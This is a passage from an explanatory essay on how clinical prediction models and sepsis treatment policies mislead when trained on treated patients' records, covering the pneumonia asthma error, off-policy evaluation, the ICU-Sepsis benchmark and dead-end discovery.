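More records of the same kind don't help, as with the relief valve that operators never opened. With 1,000 asthmatics, the 95% interval for their death rate is about 5% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000, it narrows to plus or minus 0.14 points, but it is still an interval for their death rate with intensive care.

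The researchers knew they were relying on an assumption. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wrote in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that the predictions are useful in triage only if patients with a very low risk of death in hospital also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) state the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, their paper on the rule-learning method. The assumption fails for patients with asthma.

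A warning sign looks safer in the record the more reliably doctors recognise and treat the danger. The model has plenty of data, so it estimates a narrow range of risks around the wrong number. If the danger were simply rare, a careful statistical method would give a wide range.

The record still shows the doctors' caution, but in their actions rather than in the outcomes. A policy that cloned their decisions would also send asthmatics to intensive care, without representing why, as the implicit caution hypothesis predicts. But it wouldn't save any money. The project's models predicted deaths without taking treatment into account, so a triage policy based on them would lose this caution.

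### Why the team chose the less accurate model

The most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But on the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

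The larger gap probably overstates what the team gave up by rejecting the neural network. It matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a separate set of 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 800 or 1,200 patients but 0.77 when trained on 1,601. The drop may reflect how the researchers selected the model's variables rather than a weakness of the method.

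The team still decided against using the neural network on real patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it gives each fact a visible weight, so someone could change the asthma weight from negative to zero or positive. The team could also have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

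### Editing the model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, on the same 14,199 patients. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A doctor can look at each curve separately. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise an 11% risk to about 25%.

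With 46 single terms and 10 pairs, the model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk. An expert can correct this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the model's overall level of risk.

In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and Caruana later added heart disease. These patients may also get help sooner and receive more aggressive care. Caruana believes the 1990s neural network had learned the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them.

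It is better to keep asthma in the data and edit its term after training than to remove it beforehand. Caruana warns that removing it doesn't solve the problem. Related facts such as wheezing can partly stand in for asthma, and the misleading effect then spreads over several terms, where it is harder to find.

### What an expert can't correct

Experts noticed the asthma term because it made asthma look protective. Suppose intensive care had lowered the asthmatics' risk to 11% instead of 5%, while other patients' risk stayed at 10%. The term would then show asthma as slightly dangerous, and a doctor reading the model would probably approve it. But the asthmatics' risk at home would still be 30%, and a hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 12% would send them home.

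Even an expert who spots the mistake can't determine from the record how large the correction should be. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give asthmatics a predicted risk of about 10%, a third of their true risk at home. Choosing a better number requires medical knowledge from outside the record.

Large models are also hard to check in full. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Because there were so many terms, they examined the model's predictions for three patients and showed the six most important terms for each. This can explain a particular prediction, but reviewers could easily miss a dangerous term that affects only a small group.

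### Adding the treatment to the model

Another remedy is to predict each patient's risk under each possible treatment. This requires records of similar patients who received different care. Some of the 2,287 patients in Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper were treated at home, so the paper comes closer to a test of triage.

Their neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a severe complication or other dire outcome. Doctors had sent only 280 patients home, and five of those had dire outcomes too. Doctors using the network therefore seemed able to send many more people home without additional harm, which Cooper and colleagues estimated could save about $1.5 billion a year in the US.

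However, 132 of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home had been treated in hospital, so the records contain no evidence of how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed that their outcomes would have been the same. The paper's figures imply that three of the five dire outcomes occurred among these 132 patients, despite hospital care.

We can learn more from the records about mistakes in the other direction, because they show what happened to those patients at home. Doctors had sent home 18 patients whom the network would have admitted, and three of them had dire outcomes, though the sample is small.

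Inverse probability weighting, a common way to estimate a treatment's effect from such records, gives more weight to patients who received unusual care. If two of 1,000 asthmatics went home, each would stand for 500 patients. If none went home, the method could not estimate the risk at home. The two who went home may also have looked unusually healthy to their doctors. If so, the estimated risk at home will be too low unless the records include what the doctors noticed. The same problems arise when treatment policies are learned by reinforcement learning.

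### Accurate models that cause the deaths they predict

A prediction can also be accurate because people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a high predicted risk of death. Doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can seem to improve while it does harm. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts to reserve the therapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But the fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

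Suppose the two groups are equally large. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the second group, whose survival falls to 20%. This lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%. It also widens the gap between the groups' survival rates, which raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to about 0.71, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would consider the policy a success.

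The asthma error would probably have had the opposite effect, lowering the AUC as asthmatics with a low predicted risk started to die at home. Monitoring could have caught the drop, but only after the deaths. The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients, because doctors may save those it identifies as being in danger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC signal harm in a simple setting where everyone previously received the same treatment, which is seldom true in real hospitals.

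They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it can't have improved their treatment decisions. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk of death die. Any change in treatment that affected survival would have made some of the predicted risks wrong.

Retraining can make both kinds of error worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for certain transplant patients, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, the predicted chance drops to zero. Even if ECMO improves in the meantime, these patients still won't receive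 it, so the records won't show that it could have helped them.

In another of their examples, a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it with fluids and drugs. The patients do well, so the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. If engineers retrain it without accounting for the treatment, it will learn to underestimate the danger of the warning signs. As with asthma, effective treatment has kept bad outcomes out of the records, but here the model's own warnings prompted that treatment.

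### Randomising the doctors

The most direct way to learn the risk at home would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random. Cooper and colleagues rejected this in 1997 as unethical, because some severely ill patients would have gone home. They suggested instead randomising which doctors could consult the model, then comparing how their patients fared. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend much the same design today. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials where they are practical, but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

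Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is good evidence for the model as an aid to doctors, who could presumably still admit an asthmatic patient whatever it predicted. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a hospital followed the predictions automatically.

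A trial of this size could also miss serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of the 1,743 patients had asthma and half of those, about 44, saw doctors with access to a model that made the asthma error. If the doctors sent a quarter of these 44 patients home, and this raised their risk of death from 5% to 30%, about three more patients would die. Each half of the trial would have nearly 90 other deaths, at a death rate of around 10%, so three more would not stand out.

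## Sepsis treatment policies and the doses doctors rarely gave

The pneumonia records contained no information on how asthmatics would have fared at home. Sepsis records similarly contain very little information on what happens after doses that doctors seldom give. They do contain many deaths. Sepsis is an uncontrolled immune response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it is often fatal. In the data behind the best-known sepsis policy, 22.5% of the patients died.

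Intensive-care doctors support sepsis patients' circulation with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and nobody knows the right balance for an individual patient. Doctors' practice varies widely, so researchers hoped that an algorithm could find better doses by comparing outcomes across thousands of patients.

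### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their policy, the AI Clinician, from a public database of intensive-care records called MIMIC-III:

1. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks.
2. They assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states, using measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure.
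3. They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they estimated how likely the patient was to move to each of the other states, to survive or to die.
5. An algorithm then found the combination for each state with the best long-run result. Surviving for 90 days earned 100 points, and death cost 100.

The dose levels are coarse. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), the lowest nonzero fluid level covers anything up to half a litre in four hours, and the highest covers two litres or more.

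Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician's choices were, on average, reliably better than the doctors'. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's. This is weak evidence that the policy's doses are better. If doctors use unusual doses mainly when a patient is doing badly, deaths will be more common among patients whose doses didn't match, even if the recommended doses are no better.

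As a precaution, the designers let the policy choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often, according to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues' reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

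They also tested how well their table of probabilities fitted the records by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. Of these, 22.47% died, almost exactly the real rate. This is reassuring about common treatments, but the simulated doctors choose rare treatments as seldom as real doctors do, so large errors in the table's probabilities for rare treatments would hardly affect the result.

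### Scoring a policy from other people's decisions

No patient had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so its developers had to estimate how patients would have fared. Estimating one policy's results from records of another is called off-policy evaluation. They did it by importance weighting, which Feng and colleagues used to turn crashes in dangerous simulated traffic into a realistic crash rate. Each patient gets a weight

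w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

where the product runs over all the steps of the patient's stay. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose aₜ that the patient received in state sₜ, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would choose it. The estimated value of the new policy is then the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Gᵢ is the outcome for patient i.

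If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient drops out of the estimate whenever a doctor gives a different dose, because the top of the fraction is zero for that step. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients remain after 14 steps, about the average length of stay in the AI Clinician's data, if the chance that a doctor gives the recommended dose at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps.

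| How often doctors choose the recommended dose | Patients left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% of steps | 4,877 |
| 90% of steps | 2,288 |
| 80% of steps | 440 |
| 50% of steps | 0.6 |

A policy that agrees with doctors half the time is therefore practically impossible to evaluate this way, even with 10,000 patients. A researcher with old hospital records can't get more data by running more simulated tests, as Feng and colleagues could.

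Even the patients who remain don't count equally. Their effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is the number of equally weighted patients that would give roughly the same precision. If one patient has a weight of 100 and four others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 104² / 10,004, or about 1.08.

### A policy of giving no drugs

Komorowski and colleagues rebuilt their model 500 times, and in most of these runs a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out this odd result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

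Importance weighting can make withholding all treatment look as if it saves lives. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no treatment, and have a death rate of 5%. The other 700 are seriously ill, all receive treatment, and have a death rate of 25%. Overall, 19% die. When importance weighting is used to evaluate a policy of never treating, the 700 treated patients get a weight of zero, so the estimate comes entirely from the mildly ill. The policy then seems to cut mortality from 19% to 5%.

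Komorowski and colleagues gave essentially this explanation in their reply, but denied that the problem affected the AI Clinician. On average, it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave, though less fluid. If it had benefited from the same bias, they argued, it would have recommended no treatment for most patients. This is a good argument against one failure, but it doesn't establish how many patients contributed to the AI Clinician's own score, or how typical they were.

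Jeter and colleagues also objected that patients who died despite their doctors' best efforts count against the doctors, but drop out of the AI Clinician's score if it would have treated them differently. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the estimate also drops cases where the doctors were wrong and the policy was right. That is true, but dropping both kinds of cases leaves little evidence about patients for whom the policy and the doctors disagree, the only ones whose care the policy could improve.

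Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the policy using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Their version recommended nothing for one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues rejected the example because it came from a different model and a single chosen patient, whose doctors had also done surprisingly little. Their objection seems fair, and the example proves little about the original AI Clinician.

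Three of the AI Clinician's developers also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a 2019 article led by Omer Gottesman. Sun and Tang cite it for the rule that a treatment policy must not extrapolate to combinations of condition and treatment absent from the data.

### An estimate based on two patients

Researchers now often report the effective sample size. Sun and Tang trained many sepsis policies and compared each one's estimated survival with its effective sample size. Estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was very small, and it fell as the sample size grew. A policy can therefore look excellent because very few patients contribute to its estimated survival.

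The test set had about 2,750 intensive-care stays, and 94.1% of the patients treated by doctors survived. When the records were divided into four-hour steps, one of the better-supported policies had an estimated survival rate of 94.9%, with a 95% interval from 92.5% to 96.7% and an effective sample size of 162. That estimate is indistinguishable from the doctors' result. Another policy had an estimated survival rate of 96.5%, but its effective sample size was only 19.

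The problem is more severe in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, where Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to suggest doses. They first trained the model to copy doctors. At each step it proposes eight doses, some of which may be the same, and a separate network trained on patients' outcomes picks one. Death scores −1 and survival scores +1, and later outcomes count slightly less.

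On 500 test patients, the policy's estimated score was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.091 to 0.300, excludes zero, but the effective sample size was only 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. By a rough calculation, a score of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients died, when 15% actually did, though Pei and colleagues warn against interpreting their scores as changes in mortality. The same estimation method gave random treatment a score of −1.498, which is below the lowest possible value.

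A second estimate, from a model that predicts outcomes without weighting patients, also favoured the new policy. However, that model must extrapolate when the policy chooses a dose that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. Even a simpler network that only imitated doctors had an effective sample size of just 2.5, because small differences from their behaviour compound over a long stay.

In a second hospital, Pei and colleagues forced the policies to stay closer to local practice. The estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so there may have been no benefit. They also limited the choice to five vasopressor levels and studied sicker patients, so the constraint may not be the only reason the advantage was smaller.

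Agreement with doctors is easier to measure, but it can't show that a policy improves on them, because perfect agreement would only reproduce current practice. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds pessimism to an offline algorithm by penalising recorded treatments that are far from their ten nearest neighbours in the data. With the penalty, the policy agreed with doctors 86% of the time in the last few steps of a stay, compared with 75% without it, but agreement over whole stays fell from 69% to 64%. The penalty applies only to recorded treatments, so it doesn't directly discourage doses that no doctor tried.

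### ICU-Sepsis and its 15,587 invented outcomes

Researchers can also compare policies by running them in a simulator built from the records. ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark from 2024, builds one from MIMIC-III with a method based on the AI Clinician's. Software can calculate any policy's survival rate in the simulator exactly from its table of probabilities. But the table must include an outcome for every treatment, including those that doctors rarely gave.

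*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how rarely given treatments affect the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The benchmark has 713 states and 25 treatments, which make 17,825 state-treatment pairs. A pair counts as supported if it appears in the records more than 20 times. Only 2,238 pairs, about one in eight, meet this threshold, so the benchmark's outcomes for the other 15,587 have to be invented.

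The benchmark offers two ways to handle unsupported treatments. The default, the mean rule, gives an unsupported treatment the average effect of the supported treatments in the same state. Under the alternative, the terminate rule, any unsupported treatment kills the patient. The benchmark's paper describes unsupported treatments as off limits and the automatic deaths as artificial, but policies trained on the benchmark sometimes choose such treatments anyway.

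The table shows survival rates under both rules. The third column shows the figures at the opposite extreme, where every patient who receives an unsupported treatment survives.

| Policy | Unsupported treatments are fatal | Unsupported treatments are average | Unsupported treatments always save the patient | Patients who receive at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
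| BCQ, masked | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0% |
| BCQ, unmasked | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 | 13% |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 48% |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 99% |

Under the mean rule, choosing doses at random scores almost as well as treatment by a doctor. This is because 86% of random choices are unsupported, and the benchmark evaluates each of them, however reckless, as if it were an average of the doctors' usual treatments.

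The terminate rule is just as implausible when applied to the doctors. Only 12% of their decisions are unsupported, but these add up over a stay, so nearly half of their patients would die under the rule. More than three quarters of the patients in the AI Clinician's data actually survived. Rare treatments can't have been always fatal when doctors chose them for particular patients, but they could be much more dangerous if a policy gave them to other patients for other reasons.

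### What the supported data can establish

Alif and colleagues use the rules to bound a policy's survival rate instead of choosing one rule. The terminate rule always gives a lower bound, because no outcome is worse than death, and the "always save" column gives an upper bound. Everything up to a patient's first unsupported treatment depends only on supported data, so the share of patients who reach that point is the same under any rule. For unmasked BCQ, adding this share to the lower bound gives the upper bound, 0.705 + 0.133 = 0.838.

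This upper bound is very loose. The mean rule gives a tighter one if giving an unsupported treatment once, and then continuing with the same policy, is no better than giving the average of the supported treatments in that state. Alif and colleagues call this assumption "no hidden benefit". It holds, for example, if rare treatments work like the usual ones but carry some extra risk of death. The benchmark's data can't show whether it is true.

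A comparison is certified if one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. One example involves batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline algorithm that rules out treatments doctors seem unlikely to choose. Unlike the unmasked version, the masked version also limits its final choice to treatments that ICU-Sepsis supports.

Masked BCQ never makes an unsupported choice, so its survival rate is 0.8034 under every rule. If there is no hidden benefit, unmasked BCQ's survival rate is between 0.7050 and 0.8015, so masked BCQ is certified as better. Without that assumption, the upper limit for unmasked BCQ rises to 0.838, and it is impossible to tell which is better.

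Even the certified result is fragile because the gap is 0.0019. The conclusion could fail if rare treatments raised the unmasked policy's survival 0.2 percentage points above the mean-rule figure. The gap is also about as large as the typical variation between training runs.

Without the assumption, no policy is certified to beat the doctors. The best policy that uses only supported treatments has a survival rate of 0.875, but the doctors' rate could be as high as 0.892. For the same reason, no policy is certified to beat random treatment.

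Alif and colleagues then compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. They certified 53.5% of all comparisons without assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, but nearly all of these were between two policies that choose only treatments the data support. Where at least one policy could make an unsupported choice, they certified only 6.6% of comparisons without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Half of the additional certifications would fail if rare treatments had just 9% of the largest hidden benefit that the data allow.

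This casts doubt on any ranking that gives each such policy a single score. Under the mean rule, unmasked BCQ ranks third out of 19 policies, yet it isn't certified as better than any of the others. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing each policy's whole interval and how often the policy makes unsupported choices.

### Checking the bounds where the truth is known

Nobody knows the true effects of the unsupported treatments in ICU-Sepsis, so Alif and colleagues couldn't use it to check whether a certified comparison is right. They repeated the procedure on a simpler sepsis simulator whose probabilities are all known. It has 606 states and eight treatments, which are combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. The researchers generated records with simulated doctors and compared each certified result with the truth.

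With the true probabilities for the supported treatments, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. A mathematical proof guaranteed that 110,330 of them would be right. The other 41,907 depended on the assumption of no hidden benefit and could have been wrong, so they are better evidence for the method.

In artificial problems designed so that rare actions had hidden benefits, about two thirds of the comparisons that needed the assumption were wrong (2,342 of 3,459). The certificates that didn't need it remained correct.

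A real benchmark must also estimate the probabilities of its supported treatments from a limited number of patients. When Alif and colleagues estimated them this way on the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of the certified comparisons were wrong. Most of the errors were in comparisons between two policies that used only supported treatments, so the rule for rare treatments couldn't have caused them. Using only the terminate rule and keeping the same number of comparisons, chosen for their largest gaps, gave a slightly lower error rate of 9.0%.

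Wider intervals can allow for estimation error, but they can become too wide to be useful. On the sepsis simulator, intervals with a guaranteed confidence level of 95% spanned 94% of all possible scores, and no comparison was certified.

Missing information about patients was even more damaging. In one test, diabetes status was available to the simulated doctors but not to the benchmark, and 43.7% of the comparisons the benchmark certified were wrong. Bounds on rare treatments don't correct for this, because missing information distorts the data on common treatments too.

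### When the rare treatment is the better one

The terminate rule makes the benchmark cautious because it penalizes a policy for choosing any dose doctors rarely gave. The mean rule makes such a dose look like ordinary care, whether it is a harmful overdose or a cure that doctors neglected. The records are consistent with either possibility, as they were for the relief valve that operators never opened.

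This caution can lead to a worse policy. Alif and colleagues ran the simulator with doctors who withheld antibiotics, so the best treatment was among the supported ones in only about a sixth of the situations. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge, the best policy limited to supported treatments scored −0.067, compared with 0.437 for the best possible policy.

That is an extreme case, but the simulated doctors who rarely gave vasopressors made a more believable mistake. Restricting a policy to the treatments supported by their records lowered its score by 0.117 points on the same scale. With the more competent doctors in the main tests, the same restriction barely lowered the score. Whether caution is harmful therefore depends on why a treatment is rare. Doctors may avoid it because they know it is dangerous, or because of habit, an old guideline or a shortage of equipment.

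ICU-Sepsis can't measure what a policy loses by avoiding unsupported treatments, whichever of the two rules it applies to them. If the rule makes them fatal, a policy gains nothing by using them. If it gives them the average effect of the supported treatments, they can never beat the best supported one. A policy that uses only supported treatments can therefore always match the best score on the benchmark, even if doctors have been neglecting a treatment that would save lives.

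### Emergencies lost in four-hour blocks

Researchers can also remove emergencies from records when they prepare them. The AI Clinician's data have one entry for every four hours, and Jeter and colleagues warned that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within that time. A doctor might give a vasopressor for the collapse, but the entry could show normal pressure and a vasopressor, as if the patient hadn't needed it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

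Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested this in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, using insulin treatment rather than sepsis. They first looked at real intensive-care records in which a blood sugar measurement led a doctor to change the insulin dose. When the measurement and the dose change fell into the same time block, summarising the data reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, so the measurement looked like a result of the new dose instead of the reason for it. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

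They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. They trained three algorithms on the original records, which had irregular timing, or on versions with regular intervals. All the policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records.

A standard off-policy evaluation on the summarised records did not reveal the problem, and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved when tested on the virtual patients. This is a strong warning for sepsis research, although the size of the effect may differ there because Frost and colleagues chose the times between decisions at random, whereas a doctor is likely to act sooner when a patient gets worse.

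Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records and found only small differences, with one or two hours working best overall. But they also scored the policies on summarised records, so their comparison could have missed the kind of harm Frost and colleagues found.

### From old records to patients

Some claims for these policies go well beyond the clinical evidence. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. But Komorowski and colleagues, who had tested the AI Clinician only on old records, wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. The results from Sun and Tang, Pei and colleagues, and Wanjari also come from old records, and Pei and colleagues say that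 testing on new patients must come before any clinical use.

Sepsis research is typical in this respect. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, one of them for insulin treatment. Two used simulators, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

Researchers can also test the advice on doctors without risking patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), intensive-care physicians chose doses for patient cases after seeing an AI system's recommendations. Experts had rated each combination of doses in advance. Such a study can measure whether advice leads doctors toward treatments that experts approve of, but not whether an unusual treatment would have worked better than the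 experts expected.

Randomised trials can supply some of the missing outcomes. When Komorowski and colleagues wrote their reply, one trial was testing whether some sepsis patients do better with a blood pressure below the usual target. Such a trial changes one aspect of treatment within a range that doctors consider defensible. Replacing 15,587 invented outcomes would take a great many trials, and for some of the most extreme doses, no responsible doctor would agree to run one.

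## Dead-end discovery: learning which treatments to avoid

Hospital records contain too little evidence about rare treatments to show which one is best, but they may contain enough deaths to show which treatments to avoid. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method based on this idea, dead-end discovery, and tests it on sepsis. The method produces warnings for doctors instead of recommending a dose.

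Li and colleagues deleted the falls from their robots' logs to test which algorithms could learn without them, whereas Fatemi and colleagues gave the recorded failures extra weight.

### Dead-ends and rescue states

A dead-end is a state in which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. In MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compares it to turning into a dead-end road, where every foot of the road is part of the dead-end. A patient may live for hours or days in such a state while doctors keep choosing treatments that can no longer prevent death.

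In a rescue state, at least one treatment is certain to lead to recovery or to another rescue state. Choosing a different treatment can take the patient out of a rescue state, but a patient in a dead-end cannot leave it under any treatment. Most patients are in neither kind of state.

### Turning deaths into probabilities

The method estimates two values for each treatment. The first comes from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and zero at every other step. The second comes from a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and zero otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards.

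With the first reward, the rewards in a stay add up to −1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so the average total over many stays is minus the share of patients who die. Discounting would break this match. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a death 14 steps later would count as only −0.87.

The value of giving treatment a in state s is

Q_D(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [r + max Q_D(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and r is the reward on the way there. The maximum means that the calculation assumes the best choice at every later step. So −Q_D is the lowest probability of death that anyone could achieve after giving treatment a. Fatemi and colleagues split it into three parts:

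−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads straight to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability of immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care.

The second value, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the exact Q_R equals 1 + Q_D and adds no information. But neural networks make errors, so Fatemi and colleagues train a separate network for each value and raise a flag only when both indicate danger. This guards against a random error in one network, but not against a misleading pattern in the records, because both networks learn from the same records.

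### How often a treatment may be chosen

Fatemi and colleagues propose a rule they call treatment security. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability λ or more, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ.

P_D and F_D are unknown, but Q_D is enough to apply the rule. Because M_D can't be negative, −Q_D is at least P_D + F_D, which is at least λ. So 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ, and a policy obeys the rule if it chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D.

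If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, the rule allows a policy to choose it at most 20% of the time. If a quarter of the remaining patients would die later even with the best care, M_D is 0.05 and Q_D is −0.85, so the limit based on Q_D is stricter, at 15%.

The rule can be lenient. If a treatment kills one patient in five, the rule would let a policy choose it up to 80% of the time, even if a harmless alternative existed. The rule is impossible to follow in a dead-end, where every option has a limit of zero, including giving no drugs, and the doctor has to choose one. In the sepsis study, Fatemi and colleagues used the values to raise flags and didn't build a treatment policy from these limits.

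### The squares beside the dead-end

A small grid game called Life-Gate shows where a warning is most useful. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its only input is its own coordinates. On an ordinary square, the game has a 40% chance of pushing the agent one square to the right, whatever action it chose. In the dead-end zone, the game pushes it right with a probability of 70% and otherwise holds it still, until it reaches a death gate.

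If the agent enters the zone seven squares from the gate, it survives for another ten steps on average (7 / 0.7). A learner that attributed the death to the last move would be wrong, because that move made no difference. Dead-end discovery avoids this mistake because every action in the zone has the same value, −1.

On a square with the zone directly to its right, the agent's choice still matters. Moving right leads to certain death, so its value is −1. Moving left has a 40% chance of pushing the agent into the zone, so its value is at most −0.4, but the agent may still escape. A warning could save the agent here, but not once it enters the zone. In the trained example, a threshold of −0.7 picked out most of the dead-end squares, and −0.2 gave an earlier warning.

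### Nearly 20,000 sepsis patients

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III, the database used to develop the AI Clinician. Of these, 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. The study used the same four-hour blocks and 25 dose combinations as the AI Clinician. One network compressed each patient's history, including the latest dose, into 64 numbers. The other two networks used those numbers to estimate Q_D and Q_R for each dose combination.

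Steps that end in death are rare, even in these records. If stays last 14 steps on average, as in the AI Clinician's data, these steps make up about 0.7% of the steps in the training set. The networks learn from batches of 64 steps, and a random batch would contain a step that ends in death less than half the time. Fatemi and colleagues therefore kept a separate buffer with only the last step before each death. Every batch had two steps from this buffer and 62 from the full data.

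This gives the networks many more deaths to learn from, but it also distorts the probabilities. By the same rough calculation, each final step before a death appears nearly six times as often as any other step. If 10% of similar patients die after a certain treatment, deaths make up about 39% of the training examples for that treatment. Feng and colleagues used weights to correct for their extra crashes. Fatemi and colleagues describe no such correction, so the values are better read as danger scores than as probabilities of death.

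They raised a red flag when Q_D was −0.25 or lower and Q_R was 0.75 or lower. To flag a patient's state, they applied the same thresholds to the median value of the 25 treatments, which limits the effect of a few wild estimates. The table shows how often red flags appeared among the test patients, 282 of whom died:

| Hours before the record ended | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors |
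|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
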